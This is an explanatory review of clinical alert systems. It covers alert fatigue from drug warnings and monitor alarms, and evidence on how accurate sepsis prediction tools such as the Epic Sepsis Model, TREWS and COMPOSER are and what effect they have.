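A threshold or suppression rule that works at first may stop working as patients and practices change. Noori and colleagues watched for this by applying a cumulative sum to the software instead of a patient. BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women than for men (AUC 0.81 versus 0.87), and they tracked the gap over successive 18-day periods. The cumulative sum briefly rose to 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225. They concluded that the peak probably came from the small number of patients in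 some periods.

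## Alert fatigue from drug warnings and bedside alarms

Hospitals used automated alerts long before they had software to predict deterioration. Prescribing software warns doctors about overdoses, allergies and drug interactions, and bedside monitors sound an alarm when a heart rate or oxygen reading crosses a limit. Both can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after many have proved unhelpful. Fatigue is hard to observe directly, so researchers mostly count how often doctors override a warning or how often a monitor sounds.

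### The 49% to 96% range

Papers on alert fatigue often state that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug warnings. The range comes from a literature review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. According to the full text, reprinted in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis (2009), the reviewers searched for papers published from 1980 to 2004 and found 17 on the subject. Nine of these gave override rates, and four of the nine came from Boston.

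The two ends of the range describe different warnings in different places. The 96% is for mid-level drug interaction warnings in Boston primary care. The 49% is for one type of allergy warning at a Boston teaching hospital, where the override rate then rose to 73% over five years. The range also leaves out some lower rates, such as at a hospital in Birmingham where doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings.

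An override is often the right decision. The patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years, the allergy on record may be wrong, or the drug may be worth its risk if the doctor orders blood tests to watch for harm. In one of the Boston studies, expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Three studies found harm to the patient after 2% to 6% of overrides. Of the two that also assessed whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

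Later evidence is less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Doctors accepted 40% of the warnings. Reviewers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and considered 68% appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides may be lower among all clinicians, since the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

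Override rates remain high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician said that alerts that appear when a doctor opens a patient's chart are easy to dismiss because the doctor has opened it for some other purpose. Another reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts at all. A survey that asked only about fatigue could therefore give a good result in a hospital where everyone ignores the alerts.

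### Workload, repetition and habit

Response may fall for at least two reasons. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The records held about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings.

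Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more patients or visits per year were no less likely to accept alerts.

A 30% decline in acceptance with each added reminder is steep enough to make extra reminders counterproductive. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, or 0.60 reminders per visit. With four, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it would fall to about 10%, or 0.49 per visit. Extra reminders would have this effect only if they cause the decline. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones.

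Clinicians were particularly likely to override repeated drug warnings. If they had overridden a warning the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it. Some of this may be good judgement rather than fatigue, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. Either way, these repeats take up time and almost never change the prescription.

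Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders to test whether clinicians stop noticing familiar alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against habituation, because there were only six reminders and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others a year. In an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

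### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) dismissed warnings about a dose that was dozens of times too high. Robert Wachter, who led UCSF's hospital medicine division, made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter examines highs and lows digitizing health care new book* (2015), an interview about the book, he says the hospital gave a child 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of one.

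Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old patient, had come in for a colonoscopy. A trainee doctor ordered the wrong dose of Garcia's usual antibiotic in the electronic health record. The software warned about the dose, but staff dismissed the warnings and the order went ahead. According to *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, alerts were a constant nuisance for the trainee, and even ordering paracetamol every four hours for a child with a fever triggered one.

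The nurse who received the tablets also had doubts. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scan showed that the order was for 39, which reassured her, but it could only check the tablets against the order, and the order was wrong. Her trust in the scan is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests or fails to suggest. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* recounts that the boy had a major seizure and recovered.

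Alert fatigue was one of several causes. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists others from the hospital's investigation, including an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy and a culture that may have discouraged questions. In the Birmingham study, doctors heeded serious overdose warnings more than any other kind, so the San Francisco case shows that people can miss even the warnings they usually take most seriously.

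### Counting bedside alarms

Monitors interrupt staff far more often than prescribing software does. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in UCSF's five adult intensive care units in March 2013. The units' 77 beds and 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. General Electric's healthcare business, which made the monitors, paid for the study.

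Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. This rate does not apply to all 2.5 million alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat produced unusually small electrical signals, accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

A true alarm may not need a response either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, but guidelines do not call for drug treatment in hospital if it lasts less than 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm automatically, only 12 of the 168 true alarms for it were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

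Some of the alarms came from limits that did not suit the patient. One patient with a permanently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the unit's standard limit of 130, and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150. Staff who get used to frequent alarms may miss a real emergency. Drew and colleagues describe a death, which the press reported in 2010, at a prestigious American medical centre. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them.

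The problem also affects newer equipment. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some hospitals switched alarms off because nurses could not keep up with them.

### Delaying alarms at Stanford

Oxygen readings often dip for a few seconds when a patient moves or a sensor slips. A children's hospital at Stanford University reprogrammed its monitors to give these dips time to resolve before sounding an alarm. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared four weeks before the change with four weeks after it and another four weeks two years later, covering 1,509 patients in a heart ward and an intensive care unit.

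An earlier conference poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), gives the alarm delay for each range of oxygen saturation. The monitor waited up to 60 seconds at 80–89%, 30 seconds at 70–79% and 15 seconds at 60–69%, and it sounded at once below 60%. Children whose heart defects keep their oxygen permanently low had separate settings.

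The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 82% on the heart ward and 75% in intensive care. The reduction lasted, and was 74% after two years, according to Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a summary by a company that sells monitors.

The delays were not responsible for all of this, because the hospital also loosened its limits for breathing rate and extra heartbeats. The poster gives the mean number of alarms of each type per patient per day.

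| Alarm | Heart ward, before | Heart ward, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 16.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Breathing rate | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Extra heartbeats | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 25.7 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 6.2 |

Oxygen alarms, the only type with the new delays, account for about 60% of the total fall.

Yang and colleagues checked for harm by counting rapid response calls, emergency transfers and resuscitations, and found no increase in either unit. This is encouraging, but such events are so rare that a small increase could easily go undetected in a study of two units. The comparison also spans the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients may have changed. Nurses reported fewer useless alarms, but families reported no improvement in sleep.

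A newborn unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota set out to halve brief oxygen alarms and, as a check, tracked how much time babies spent in the target oxygen range (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*). This measure can pick up smaller effects because every monitored baby contributes to it, whether or not there is an emergency.

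### What each remedy can miss

Looser limits and delays remove different alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated the most that each could achieve on one unit.

| Alarm | Looser limit | Reduction from looser limit | Reduction from 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 88% instead of 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 75 mmHg instead of 80 | 68% | 11% |
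| Slow heart rate | 35 a minute instead of 40 | 8% | 55% |

Delaying alarms prevents few of those for low blood pressure, probably because a cuff measures it only intermittently and a low reading stands until the next one. Heart rate dips, by contrast, often end within seconds. The estimated reductions in alarms are upper bounds because the data don't show which patients would also have crossed the looser alarm limit.

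A looser limit misses a patient who stays just inside it for hours. Delaying the alarm instead would still catch that patient, but it misses repeated short dips. A child whose oxygen fell to 85% for 20 seconds every few minutes would never set off the Stanford oxygen alarm. The hospital's breathing-rate change may be riskier, because its monitors no longer sounded for slow breathing unless the rate fell below three breaths a minute. A child taking eight breaths a minute would not set off the breathing alarm, and the oxygen alarm might not sound either, because extra oxygen can keep saturation normal for some time when breathing is too slow.

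New alarm settings do not always reduce fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings in an intensive care unit and trained its nurses, but concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that this was not enough.

Another remedy is to sort alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt clinicians and the rest go to a passive display or a routine list. The software may rank a serious problem too low to interrupt anyone. Labeling alerts by severity may also make little difference on its own. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, severity had a large effect on how often clinicians overrode overdose warnings, but much less effect for drug interaction warnings.

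| Warning | Overrides, more serious | Overrides, less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose, Birmingham hospital | 27% | 53% |
| Drug interaction, Birmingham hospital | 85% | 93% |
| Drug interaction, Boston primary care | 89% | 85% |

Some hospitals make serious warnings harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan requires a password to override them. This forces doctors to pause, but it also slows down those who have a good reason to override.

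Removing useless alerts for everyone is hard because staff disagree about which ones are useless. Researchers at a Dutch hospital asked doctors and pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 warnings that doctors often overrode. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008), they concluded that turning them off across the whole hospital would be a problem, because doctors' knowledge of the drugs varied, as did wards' routines for monitoring patients. Cardiologists may already know about a risk that surgeons don't, so the hospital could turn off that warning only for cardiologists, or send it to a pharmacist.

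Removing alerts can also make fatigue look milder than it is. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists override 93% of 1,000 alerts, they accept 70. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always override, they still accept 70 of the remaining 500, so the override rate falls to 86%. To tell whether fatigue has eased, a hospital should count how many important warnings staff act on before and after the change.

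## The Epic Sepsis Model and its missed cases

In a 2021 test, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still produced many false alerts. Hospitals usually accept false alerts because they expect to miss fewer patients. Epic, the electronic health record company, had released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it. The model is separate from the Epic Deterioration Index, which screens for clinical deterioration of any kind.

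### Scores and thresholds

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, which gives each item of patient data a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It uses data from the electronic health record, including whether the patient is on antibiotics, and updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes.

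Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and that a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. These are low thresholds. Epic's own figures, quoted in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

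### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted only scores from before sepsis began. The table is calculated from their totals at a score threshold of 6.

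| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Specificity was 83% and the positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The paper first gave the number of patients to assess as 15, and the journal corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

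Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught didn't need the alert, because doctors gave 660 of them antibiotics in time. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Wong, Otles and colleagues had left out hospitalisations eligible for live alerts, so the software had not prompted those 660 prescriptions. Staff would have to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

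Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65, though it varied greatly between hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

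The Michigan hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. It later turned the alerts back on, using the model's first version until it moved to the second.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would address the complaint about false alerts, but the model would miss even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

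The difference in how sepsis was defined better explains the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria with an onset time. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not the hour it began, so a tester cannot tell which scores came early enough to help.

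### Label leakage

Even a score from before the official onset may come too late. Suppose a doctor sees the woman on the surgical ward at 6.15 a.m., suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 6.30 the antibiotics push her score over the threshold. At 8 a.m. a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The alert would count as 90 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis for 15 minutes when it appeared.

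Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer (the "label") has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it. A model with this problem can look accurate when tested on old records without giving clinicians any new information.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then evaluated the model three times, with an earlier cut-off each time.

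| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

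Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Earlier in a stay, there are fewer test results and the patient may look less ill. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so a large part of the decline may reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early.

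The strictest cut-off may also be too strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test has not yet made a diagnosis, and an alert at that point could still bring antibiotics forward. But when the researchers ignored the diagnostic tests and counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was still only 0.55.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Epic developed it with the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, consider that the redesign dealt with the earlier methodological concerns, including the use of antibiotics as an input. However, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026),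 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list medication administration among the new model's inputs, so some information about treatment may still reach it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

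| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before that order, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version did better than the first at every site and threshold. The first version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The fourth row matters most for label leakage because it uses only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUC barely falls. The lead times also look useful, although they cover only the cases the model caught.

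The alerts were live during this test, so an alert may have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later made the patient count as a sepsis case. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version silently during 198,494 visits in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The second version's AUC was 0.89.

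The researchers found no drop in the AUC for Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. This drop could be a sign of leakage, since lactate was often the first test that Michigan's doctors ordered, or it could come from a change in the patients being compared. A second measure, which reflects predictive value across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as it would if the analysis now covered a smaller group with a higher rate of sepsis.

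### How the counting changes the figures

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same model against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is the basis for quality reporting by American hospitals, and the Adult Sepsis Event is used for public health surveillance. The last two columns show results at a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median lead time before onset |
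|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the best AUC (0.94) but a lower predictive value (6%) than Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients meet its criteria. A supplier and a critic could therefore both cite accurate figures to support opposite views of the model. Differences between the definitions also make it risky to compare the 2021 validation directly with the newer ones.

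Sepsis-3 has a more basic problem for testing alerts. The version that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient as infected only if clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would therefore count as healthy, and an alert about her would count as false. An alert could help these patients most, but none of these tests can show how many of them the model finds.

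The official onset may also come later than treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to give antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They may have acted sooner than they would on a ward, because people reading a written case know that something is wrong with the patient. Still, an alert 3.4 hours before the official onset may come after the time when clinicians would want to start treatment.

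The time window also greatly affects how many alerts count as correct. If an alert fires on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert is correct when the window is the whole stay but wrong when it is 12 hours. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged every score above the threshold separately, they found that one in every 4 to 8 alerts was correct over the whole stay, but only one in every 21 to 35 was correct within 12 hours. The longer window suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the shorter one is closer to what a nurse needs to know when a pager goes off.

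*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) shows how much the model's measured performance depends on whether researchers count patients or scores. The team ran the second version of the model silently, without local retraining, during 31,951 hospitalisations at three Massachusetts hospitals. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. With repeated scores through the stay, each judged on whether sepsis occurred in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

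Counting by patient makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alert about them.

When the researchers silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, because early false alerts often silenced the model just before sepsis began. This analysis may understate how useful the model is on a real ward. It would count an alert nine hours before onset as false, but a nurse might still be watching the patient more closely when sepsis began.

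### Missed cases and false alerts since 2022

The second version can still be criticized for missing too many patients, though the criticism that it only repeats what doctors already suspect is much weaker. A sensitivity of 60% means the model misses four cases in ten, and that figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught none of them, its sensitivity there would be about 42%. Doctors were probably already treating many of these patients, so the harm may be smaller than a sensitivity of 42% would imply.

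A lower threshold would catch more cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits, most of them wrongly. Hospitals also cannot safely copy each other's thresholds, since the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The older criticisms still apply wherever the first version is running. In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, and that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

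None of these validations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that points to a benefit from Epic's sepsis alerts. In that before-and-after comparison, by Cull and colleagues (2023), the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to record more mild cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would fall without the alerts preventing any deaths.

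## Sepsis alerts that a nurse or doctor must confirm

Some sepsis alerts require a nurse or doctor to record whether the patient seems to have sepsis or needs a doctor's attention. Researchers have measured survival with several of these systems, which few had done for the Epic Sepsis Model. The results are more encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the software and how much from the people who had to respond to it.

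### Confirming, dismissing or pausing a TREWS alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to estimate patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic health records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at a 285-bed American hospital, where it replaced a pop-up alert based on fixed rules. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to order another lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

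The TREWS page lists the measurements that went into the score and puts a star beside the most important ones. To identify these, the software replaces each value in turn with the population average and recalculates the risk. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward has an estimated risk of 30%, and substituting an average breathing rate would lower it to 18%. If no other value made as much difference, her breathing rate would get a star.

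The doctor can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until she has more information. Without the pause, an unsure doctor would have to guess or leave the alert unanswered. Nurses enter their own assessment on the same page, where doctors can also order treatment.

Clinicians wanted to be able to verify alerts at the bedside, so the developers set the software to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This probably made doctors more willing to accept the alerts, but it also made them somewhat later. Because organ dysfunction is part of sepsis, such an alert may come before clinicians diagnose sepsis, but not long before sepsis begins.

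Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals and produced 31,591 alerts, about nine a day at each hospital. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 38% may be slightly too high, because the clinicians had just seen the alert and may have been inclined to agree with it.

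Henry and colleagues also interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at the first hospital. None fully understood the model, and most did not think an explanation of its logic would change their decisions. They came to trust TREWS by watching it work and hearing colleagues recommend it, and they had little time to study features such as the stars. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". When confirming an alert, these clinicians relied mostly on seeing the patient rather than on checking the model's reasoning.

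### Prompt and late confirmation

Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes with TREWS in 2022. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of AI systems in clinical use. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

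All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared alerts that got a prompt response with alerts that didn't, and had no group without alerts. It also did not randomly assign which alerts would get a prompt response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may be slow to answer alerts and to do everything else.

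The invented figures below show how this could produce a difference even if confirming an alert had no effect. Mortality is 12% on well-staffed shifts and 18% on overstretched ones, however quickly staff answer the alert.

| | Well-staffed shifts | Overstretched shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with prompt confirmation | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Deaths among them | 96 | 72 | 168 (14.0%) |
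| Patients without it | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 24 | 108 | 132 (16.5%) |

Mortality is 2.5 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly, but only because most of those patients were on well-staffed shifts. Researchers can correct for this if they have good staffing data, but hospital records rarely show how stretched a team was at a particular hour.

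Other differences between the groups could bias the result in either direction. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the sepsis is obvious, and patients with obvious sepsis may get better care with or without the software. But if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients, prompt confirmation will look less useful than it is. The study excluded patients who had already received antibiotics, the clearest cases in which the alert came too late to matter, but not patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and were waiting for test results. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias, mainly because of these differences between the groups.

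### How COMPOSER declines to score a patient

A clinician can give a better answer if the software does not score patients it has no basis for scoring. The University of California San Diego's COMPOSER model marks such patients "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The software condenses a patient's data into a short numerical summary, then compares it with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the summary is too unlike the stored examples, the software gives no prediction. Otherwise, a neural network estimates the risk of sepsis.

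A patient may be unfamiliar to the model because someone mistyped a temperature, because most of her blood tests are missing, or because her hospital treats a different mix of patients from the one where the model was trained. An ordinary model would still give her a risk score, and staff might take a low score as a sign that she was well.

Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units. In emergency departments, it withheld 14% to 16% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% for patients with it. Across the groups tested, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their predictions withheld during the relevant period, so withholding added few missed cases.

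In the emergency department of a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.038 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.172 for an ordinary neural network. In a department with 20 patients, this would mean one false alarm about every 80 minutes instead of three or four an hour. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's first step, so declining to predict may not account for the whole difference. COMPOSER's positive predictive value was only slightly higher, at 13.4% compared with 13.0%. Since both models ran at 80% sensitivity, such a large fall in false alarms should have raised the predictive value much more. The two measures probably count alerts in different ways.

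About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who had some other serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation. A nurse's visit to one of these patients may still have been useful.

How a nurse or doctor should respond to an indeterminate result is less clear. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating cases with a lot of missing data, for which staff could order more tests, from cases that are unusual in other ways. If the software shows nothing when a result is indeterminate, the nurse or doctor cannot tell whether it calculated a low risk or could not assess the patient.

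### Nurse alerts in San Diego

UC San Diego turned on COMPOSER's alerts at two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues explain that the alert appears only when someone has the patient's chart open (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024). An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might not open a given patient's chart for a while. Nurses open charts more often, so the hospital sent the alert to them and let them decide whether to involve a doctor.

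The alert shows the main reasons for the score and lets the nurse answer that she suspects no infection, that sepsis tests or treatment are already in progress, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. If she chooses the last, she can message the doctor from the alert. Answering that she suspects no infection silences the alert for eight hours, so a nurse who wrongly rules out an infection gets no second warning for most of a shift. The other two answers silence it for 12 hours.

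The departments had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unanswered and notified a doctor about roughly 55%. In earlier tests at this threshold, 20% of alerts were right. If that also held in live use, nurses screened out some false alerts, but at least 35 of every 55 messages they sent to doctors were about patients who did not have sepsis.

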